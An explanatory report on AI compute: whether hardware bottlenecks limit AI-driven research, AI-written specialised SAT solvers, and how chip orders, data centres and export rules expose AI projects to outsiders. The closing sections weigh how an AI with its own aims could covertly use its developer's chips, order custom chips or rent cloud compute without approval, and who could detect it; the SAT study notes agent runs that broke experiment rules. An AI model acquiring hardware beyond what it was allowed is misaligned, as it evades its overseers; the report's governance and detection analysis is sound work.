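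GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored below o1 and o3. The table shows that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text in the first stage of training, is a poor guide to ability. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers, can raise a model's ability without changing its pretraining loss. But reinforcement learning also uses chips, so the table doesn't show that the later gains came without extra hardware.

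### Do experiments keep research tied to hardware?

Kaplan's two statements are consistent if finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing. Many machine learning ideas sound good but fail, so researchers have to train models to find out which ones work. A company with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would have a long list of untested ideas. As the easy ideas run out, each new improvement would also take more experiments.

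Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, sets out a mathematical version of this argument that Epoch AI had made. It borrows a formula that economists use for factories:

**pace of progress = (½*K*ᵖ + ½*L*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)**

*K* is the computing available for experiments and *L* is the amount of thinking by people or AIs. Both equal 1 today, so the pace is also 1. The number *p* sets how well one can replace the other. If *p* is negative, *L*ᵖ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and the pace cannot exceed *K* × 2^(−1/*p*).

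Epoch AI took a *p* of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. This value gives a ceiling of 2^2.5, so even unlimited thinking would make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Published estimates of *p* for other parts of the economy give ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists typically measured changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, while AI could multiply research thinking by thousands or more. The estimates also count only the number of workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Over long periods, companies find new ways to organise work around whatever is plentiful, and fast AIs might do that in weeks.

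His most convincing reply is that when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the number of experiments would grow even with fixed hardware. Algorithms have also kept improving over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which left room for fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models. This is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size count.

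Davidson also argues that a ceiling below ten is implausible because abundant thinking could help in many ways, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. This argument is weaker, since it relies on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers. He thinks *p* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computation within a year.

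#### What better chips would do

The formula also shows how much each side should expect better chips to speed up software progress. Suppose AI supplies 1,000 times as much research thinking as a company has today, and its chips then become five times as efficient. The table gives the pace of software progress compared with today's. The first column of results uses Epoch AI's figure, the second uses the middle of Davidson's range, and the third uses the value Forethought assumed in an earlier report.

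| Chips | *p* = −0.4 | *p* = −0.1 | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 4.9 | 18 | 32 |
| Five times better at running AI researchers | 5.2 | 29 | 71 |
| Five times better at experiments | 21 | 50 | 71 |
| Five times better at both | 24 | 88 | 158 |

If Epoch AI is right, chips that only run AI researchers faster would add about 7% to the pace of research, because the company would already have far more ideas than it could test. Chips for experiments would more than quadruple the pace. Research would speed up about fivefold and then get no faster until new hardware arrived, so AI progress would be limited by the one to three years that a new chip takes. If Davidson is right, the pace could rise 18-fold or more before any new chip arrived, and every kind of chip would then raise it further.

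The two sides therefore disagree most about inference chips such as Jalapeño, where custom designs have also shown the clearest gains. The difference may be smaller in practice, because reinforcement learning makes a model generate a lot of text, so a fast inference chip would help with some experiments too.

Present-day results can't easily settle the question. With today's amount of thinking, the formula predicts that chips five times better at experiments would make research 2.0 to 2.2 times as fast for all three values of *p*. The predictions become clearly different only once AI has multiplied the amount of thinking many times over.

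The best evidence so far comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, though with great uncertainty, and did not expect a major shortage of computing, data or ideas to stop progress in the next 12 months. But METR had little confidence in that forecast, and Anthropic had removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

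Research computing is the computing used for experiments, as distinct from the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. After allowing for that, AI's own share of the speedup is below 50%. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing to the power of 0.45. By that formula, doubling the efficiency of every research chip would make progress about 37% faster.

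Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that barring AI companies from using more than 15% of their computing for research on more capable models, from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability) by a year. Their example company uses 64% of its computing for this research. Better chips would weaken the limit because it applies to a share of a company's computing, not a fixed amount. If the company's chips became 4.3 times as efficient, 15% of its computing would do as much work as 64% did before.

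### Specialised software needs no factory

Engineers can also specialise software for a narrow job. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) tested whether AI could do this cheaply for SAT solvers, which are programs that determine whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, "A or B, and not both" is true when A is true and B is false. Engineers turn many practical problems into this form, such as checking whether two circuits do the same thing.

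The researchers used 189 families of SAT problems from more than 20 years of competitions. For each family, an AI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new solvers from scratch, with up to two hours of working time and ten rounds of testing on outside machines. The agent saw results for 80% of the problems (the training problems), and the researchers scored the solvers on the rest. They compared each new solver with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family's training problems. The score was the running time in seconds, or 1,200 if the solver failed to answer within ten minutes.

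The specialists beat the general solvers on 121 of the 189 families. Their scores were 12 times better on average, or five times better after counting the time needed to check the answers. The average specialist cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. The researchers also built a general solver from more than a hundred early specialists, and it won the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

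As with chips, the gains came from giving up generality. One family of problems asks whether a given number of rooks can be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A general solver treats the problem as a long formula and searches through it. A specialised solver detects the chessboard structure and answers no if there are more rooks than rows. The agents mostly found a suitable method in existing research and wrote a fast version of it. They invented no new algorithms.

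Checking sometimes cancelled the gain. On one family of problems, a specialist was 917 times better than the general solver until the researchers included the checking time, which made it almost four times worse. On another, the specialist did about 10,000 times worse than the general solver because the hidden test included a rearranged formula unlike anything the agent had seen. The researchers had to repeat seven runs that broke the rules of the experiment.

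Specialised solvers are only worth building for large amounts of similar work. In simulations that included the time spent writing the solver, specialising was the best choice for most problem families only when there were more than about 2,000 problems to solve. When specialised solvers were put into five real systems, they beat the tools already in use on new problems in only two. Some of the other systems had faster methods than turning the problem into SAT.

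The method needs a variety of workloads, a measurable goal and answers that a computer can check with little computation. A SAT solver meets all three conditions, so nobody has to trust the code the AI wrote. Much other software has no such check, including operating systems, according to Green and colleagues. Where the conditions hold, a failed attempt costs tens of dollars and takes an hour or two, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars and about two years for a chip.

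Both of the successful deployments were in circuit checking, which means proving that two versions of a circuit behave identically. Chip designers do this as part of verification, which takes much of the time before a design is sent for manufacture, so specialised software could help produce the next specialised chip sooner.

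## What a large chip order reveals to outsiders

A company can't keep a custom accelerator to itself the way it can with specialised software, because other companies have to help make, house and power it. Each of them learns something about the order, and some of that reaches governments and the public. People who want early warning of a major AI project, or of an AI getting hardware without permission, hope that such orders will be hard to hide.

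### What each supplier learns

Suppliers usually sign confidentiality agreements, and a buyer tells each one only what it needs to know. The table covers an order of 100,000 accelerators, the size used earlier to estimate factory capacity.

| Supplier | What it learns | What it can't easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| Design partner | Architecture, schedule and planned volume | How the buyer will use the chips later |
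| Design-software vendor | Number of licences, and which ready-made circuits the buyer wants | The design, if the buyer runs the software on its own machines |
| Foundry | The complete layout and the number of wafers | Who will really use the chips |
| Packaging company | Size of the processor, and number of finished accelerators | Where they will go |
| Memory maker | Type and number of memory stacks | The processor's design |
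| Server builder | Racks, network and delivery addresses | What software will run |
| Bank | Total cost, and who is expected to pay it back | Whether the technical claims are true |
| Electricity supplier | Location, megawatts and start date | Which chips will use the power |

Some suppliers can work out more than the buyer tells them. An order for 630,000 HBM stacks, at six per chip, points to about 105,000 accelerators. A licence for the circuit that connects a processor to HBM suggests that the buyer is designing an accelerator, because few other chips use that memory.

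The foundry has the most detailed information, but it is hard to interpret. A finished design arrives as billions of shapes on dozens of layers. The foundry's software checks that the factory can print the shapes, which doesn't require knowing what the circuits calculate. An engineer could probably recognise a large accelerator from its repeated blocks of arithmetic units. The foundry relies mainly on what the customer says to find out who will use the chips.

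A hardwired chip gives away far more. The masks contain the model's weights, so somebody with the masks could in principle reconstruct the model.

Outsiders learn about a large chip order in pieces. Listed companies tell investors about contracts large enough to change their forecasts, local authorities publish permits, and employees talk to journalists. Reuters reported on OpenAI's chip team 13 months before Jalapeño's tape-out, but the public had no detailed performance figures until OpenAI released them in August 2026. Governments can learn more because they can require companies to hand over records.

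### The unnamed $10 billion customer

On 4 September 2025 Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told investors that a fourth customer had ordered $10 billion worth of custom AI chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He didn't name the customer, saying only that "one of these prospects released production orders to Broadcom" in the previous quarter. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* reported a widespread rumour that the buyer was OpenAI, and suggested that the order could cover several million processors.

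Tan said on Broadcom's next earnings call, in December, that the buyer was Anthropic and that it had since ordered another $11 billion of hardware, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. TrendForce, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic had ordered racks of Ironwood, the Google TPU that Broadcom helps to make. The press had therefore been wrong about both the buyer and the chip for three months.

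The guess was reasonable, since journalists already knew that OpenAI was designing a chip with Broadcom. The chip's schedule would have ruled it out, because customers order production after tape-out and Jalapeño didn't reach tape-out until November 2025. Broadcom and OpenAI knew the schedule in September, but outsiders didn't.

The estimate of several million processors was probably wrong too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that price, $10 billion buys 385 megawatts, enough for about 316,000 chips rated at 700 watts each. Ironwood's price and power may differ from these figures, but a tenfold difference is unlikely.

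Later disclosures filled in some gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* describes a 2026 Broadcom filing that gives the scale of a further expansion. According to the filing, most of the new infrastructure will be in the United States, and the expansion depends on Anthropic's continued commercial performance, so the plan may change. The number of chips in the original order and the buildings they went to remained unconfirmed.

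Broadcom had a reason to disclose the order, because Tan was raising the company's revenue forecast on the same call, but it had much less reason to name the customer. On the December call, Tan mentioned a $1 billion order for late 2026 from a fifth customer, also unnamed. A supplier with no shareholders to inform could have kept both orders secret, and a $100 million order might have been too small to mention.

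### Power, buildings and cooling

A large order becomes more visible when the chips arrive, because the owner has to plug them in somewhere. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers convert between chips and power. Processors, memory, networking and other computing equipment raise the power per chip by a factor of about 1.74, which gives the site's IT power. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply add more. At peak, the whole site draws about 1.2 times its IT power if a large cloud company runs it, and about 1.4 times otherwise. For *N* chips rated at *w* watts:

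**site power = *N* × *w* × 1.74 × (1.2 to 1.4)**

100,000 chips of 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts alone. IT power is 122 megawatts, and the whole site needs 146 to 171 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1,250 watts per chip for a complete Jalapeño system gives a similar IT power of 125 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates the total cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

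| Chips of 700 watts | IT power, megawatts | Site power, megawatts | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 | 7–9 | $230 million |
| 16,000 | 19 | 23–27 | $740 million |
| 100,000 | 122 | 146–171 | $4.6 billion |

The middle row is roughly what a large training run needs. An H100 GPU can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If it reaches 40% of that in practice, 16,000 of them can do 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that.

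#### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and public records, then study satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that cooling in particular makes the largest sites hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which has to be removed.

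The researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity varies with the number and size of fans. They then counted the units at a site and converted the total capacity into IT power. A building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, so they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which would remove about 212 megawatts of heat by the industry rule of thumb that every 3 gallons per minute removes about 4.4 kilowatts.

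Permits also help show what a company plans to build. Backup generators burn diesel, so owners normally need an air-quality permit that lists them. But plans go out of date, and some sites have less backup power than they use at their peak. Estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power for each building at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

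Where researchers had a reference figure, most of the cooling estimates fell between 77% and 118% of it, although the researchers had adjusted the method using those same figures. A separate analysis found that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site with 100,000 chips, that would put the estimated count between about 71,000 and 140,000, even if the researchers knew which chip the site used.

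The method can also go badly wrong. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Satellite images also may not show who is using the chips, since AI developers often rent space in other companies' buildings under secret terms.

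Missing sites are a bigger problem for outsiders than inaccurate estimates of the sites they know about. In December 2026, Epoch AI compared the sites in its database with estimates of chip sales and estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. It seems easier for outsiders to estimate how many AI chips exist than to find them. Data centres under 100 megawatts are the most likely to escape notice, and a 100-megawatt site could hold roughly 60,000 chips of 700 watts.

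#### Huawei's site at Horinger

The same techniques work in China, where outsiders have fewer public documents to use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. Its researchers reconstructed how the site grew:

| Date of evidence | What the researchers concluded | IT power, megawatts |
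|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Workers begin clearing land | 0 |
| June 2025 | First building is running | 42 |
| May 2026 | Second building is running | 87 |
| August 2026 | Third building is running | 170 |

Small details in satellite images can indicate that a building is in use, such as cars parked outside or the coloured smears that turning fans leave over the cooling towers. But the researchers can date a change only to the period between two images. The second building wasn't fully running in March 2026 and was running in May, so the date could be wrong by two months.

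Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the figures used to check the power estimate, and they agree fairly well. Four buildings, one not yet operating, have 286 megawatts of cooling. The substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. The number of chips is less certain because nobody outside has counted them. The researchers inferred about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones from the power and from Huawei's estimated sales.

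Horinger shows how early outsiders can see a large project that nobody is hiding. The land clearing was visible 20 months before the first building started running. Huawei announced the site and officials held a ceremony when work began, so Horinger doesn't show whether outsiders could find a secret site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

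A site's power use is a poor guide to its computing speed when the chips are unusual. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so two sites with identical cooling could differ 2.5-fold in computing capacity. If the fivefold efficiency estimate for the HC1, a custom hardwired chip, held for larger models, a 122-megawatt site full of such chips could serve as many users as a 610-megawatt site full of GPUs, but it would look smaller in a satellite image.

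### The argument for tracking hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known case for overseeing AI through its hardware. AI developers also need data and algorithms, but people can copy those for almost nothing. Chips are physical objects, and a large data centre is detectable because of the power it uses. One with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Officials can count chips and look up their performance, and a chip's owner can refuse to let somebody use it. Very few companies can make the chips. TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

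Some of this argument applies well to custom chips, because they come from the same foundry as GPUs and ordering a new design involves more suppliers than buying finished GPUs. The claim that computing is easy to measure applies less well. A data sheet may list a hardwired chip's speed, but that number is hard to compare with a GPU's because the chip runs only one model.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to what outsiders can detect. Owners could hide data centres underground or inside other industrial buildings. Images of a data centre don't show which AI models are inside, and getting that information from owners would raise privacy concerns. Training spread across many sites would be harder to spot. Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find the computers running individual copies of a finished model, because each copy needs so little computing. They also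 recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls.

Better algorithms widen the gaps in what outsiders can detect. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a sixth each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 2,800 in two years, at a site drawing 4 or 5 megawatts. Chips twice as efficient at training would halve both numbers. But the largest projects have become easier to see, because the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Tracking hardware is therefore much better for finding the leading developer than for finding one that reaches the same ability two years later.

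Governments have only partly followed the advice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government the location and computing power of their large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

#### Checking an agreement

The same evidence could help verify an international agreement on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, recommends satellite images as one of several methods, arguing that inspectors can't rely only on permits and company statements.

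How much images would help depends on what the agreement limits. They could reveal a new 500-megawatt site in a country that had promised not to build one. They would be almost useless for checking the 15% limit on research computing that Larsen and Dean proposed, because a chip produces the same sort of heat whether it is running an experiment or answering customers. Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre. Sastry and colleagues list ways to monitor work without exposing private data among the ideas governments might explore.

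#### Numbers inside the chips

Inspectors could also identify individual chips. During testing, a manufacturer can permanently store a unique number in each chip by burning out microscopic fuses. Software can read the number, and some chips contain a secret key that helps to prove it is genuine. If investigators find a GPU somewhere it shouldn't be, they can ask its maker for the name of the first buyer.

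A chip's identifying number is useful only if somebody reads it and has a record to compare it with. The number doesn't show where the chip is, and a record of the first sale doesn't cover later ones. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips, which would fill some of these gaps if owners had to report every transfer.

Inspectors could check what buyers of Nvidia GPUs report to a registry against Nvidia's sales records. The designer of a custom chip may also own it, and could then leave chips off the registry without contradicting any sales records. Inspectors would instead have to compare the registry with the foundry's count of wafers and the packaging company's count of finished accelerators.

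### An order that TSMC saw and misunderstood

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, but they ended up in Huawei's accelerators despite the US ban. The House Select Committee on China (2026), in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million and the number of dies in the millions.

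The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when researchers at TechInsights found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's processors. By then TSMC had been making the dies for between ten months and almost two years. It could stop further shipments, but it couldn't get back the dies that had already reached Huawei. TSMC now faces a potential penalty of $1 billion.

TSMC had the whole layout and made every wafer, so it knew what it was making and how many, but it was wrong about who the chips were for. If Huawei received two million dies, the order was about 20 times as large as the 100,000-chip order estimated earlier. This case is the strongest evidence against relying on an order's size to reveal its purpose, and it involved the company on which the argument for tracking hardware depends most.

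### Checking the foundry's customers

The US government responded in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries had until then relied largely on what customers told them about a chip's performance and had trouble detecting false statements. The rule instead requires foundries to assume that any advanced processor ordered on a 16-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip unless one of a few exceptions applies.

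The main exceptions depend on who designed the chip, though an approved packaging company can also resolve the question. "Approved" designers have applied to the US government and passed its review. "Authorised" designers meet set criteria while they wait for approval, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that the rule adds quarterly reporting for them. These reports let the US government learn about some orders well before the public does.

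For more than a year, it was unclear whether the whole rule still applied. Its licence requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for controlling chip exports worldwide, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce that plan. Moolenaar warned in August 2026 that a foundry might conclude it could skip the checks, though the committee believed TSMC and others were still following them.

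A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of the doubt. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Designers based outside Taiwan and a list of mostly allied countries can no longer qualify as authorised. Israel is excluded, so companies there without approval face immediate disruption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that foundries also have fewer ways to overcome the assumption that a chip is restricted. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

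The list of approved designers is probably short. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline from 13 April to 31 December, which the bureau expected to add only 20 approved designers. A new company that wants an advanced chip made would therefore stand out. But the checks are meant to keep restricted chips away from China and a few other countries, and they don't cover whether the designer plans to use its chips safely.

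### Chips that change hands after the sale

Foundry checks can't stop someone from diverting a chip after a legitimate customer has bought it. Many accounts point to recent US smuggling cases. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), for example, lists Operation Gatekeeper, which involved $160 million of hardware, and a $2.5 billion indictment connected with servers made by Supermicro.

At Epoch AI's $26 billion per gigawatt, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips of 700 watts, and $2.5 billion about 79,000. Smugglers' customers probably pay more than the normal price, so the real numbers may be lower. Even so, the larger case would be close to the 100,000-chip order. The smaller one is about the size of the order that would struggle to get into TSMC's queue, which suggests that a buyer who needs a few thousand accelerators may find it easier to buy existing ones than to order new ones.

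Court cases don't show how much smuggling investigators miss. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme for checking customers' identities, both to enforce its existing rules and to learn how people get around them. Customs records offer some evidence of where chips go, though smugglers have reason not to report accurately. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs records with figures for domestic production.

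More countries now have to keep track of imports. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US companies that report their shipments. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would let officials compare the two. For example, 5,000 chips of 700 watts would draw 3.5 megawatts for the chips alone, so a data centre that declared that many but drew 80 megawatts would have to explain the difference.

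#### Renting instead of buying

Companies can rent computing time without ordering any chips, so the November rule covers foreign data centres that give companies headquartered in China, or in some other restricted countries, remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers need a licence if the access exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832 units. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, which together draw less than one megawatt of IT power.

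A satellite survey would not detect a customer of that size, so the rule depends on paperwork. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before sending the chips. Sophgo's order is a reason for caution, because it got through when TSMC believed what a customer said about itself.

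### What this means for the two kinds of AI

When a developer orders chips for its models, outsiders will probably learn of a large project long before it is finished. They may get the buyer wrong for a few months, as they did with Anthropic, and will know only roughly how many chips were ordered. A government that demands records from the foundry could get more accurate information on both. Neither would learn much about what the chips are for, because the same accelerators can run models that answer customers' questions, run research experiments or run thousands of copies of a model as AI researchers.

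If a developer was going to buy 100,000 accelerators anyway, an AI with aims of its own might benefit from the order without doing anything outsiders could notice. The order, the building and the power bill would look the same whether or not the AI intended to misuse some of the hardware. Only people with access to the developer's systems could tell the difference, by checking which programs run on the chips and who started them.

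The trail would be a much bigger obstacle for an AI that tried to order its own custom chips without its developer's approval. It would need a company, money, a design partner, a place in the foundry's queue and somewhere to install the chips, and people at each supplier would ask questions. Since November it would also need a designer that the US government accepts, or a licence. Sophgo deceived TSMC for at least ten months, but it was a chip design company ordering a plausible product, backed by Huawei's engineers.

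Such an AI would have little reason to try, because it could run on existing chips without anyone placing an order with a foundry. In OpenAI's tests, one GB300 GPU processed about 16,500 tokens per second at its peak on DeepSeek R1, about a ninth of them output tokens. A hundred of these GPUs would generate about 180,000 output tokens per second, enough to run several thousand copies at 20 tokens per second each, and would draw a few hundred kilowatts.

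Renting hardware leaves different evidence from buying it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of them rent it out and have records of each customer's account, payments and usage, so a cloud company is better placed than a foundry, a satellite analyst or a customs officer to notice an AI renting hardware for itself. But it would have to pick out one unusual customer among many ordinary ones, and under the export rules it is supposed to look for Chinese ownership.
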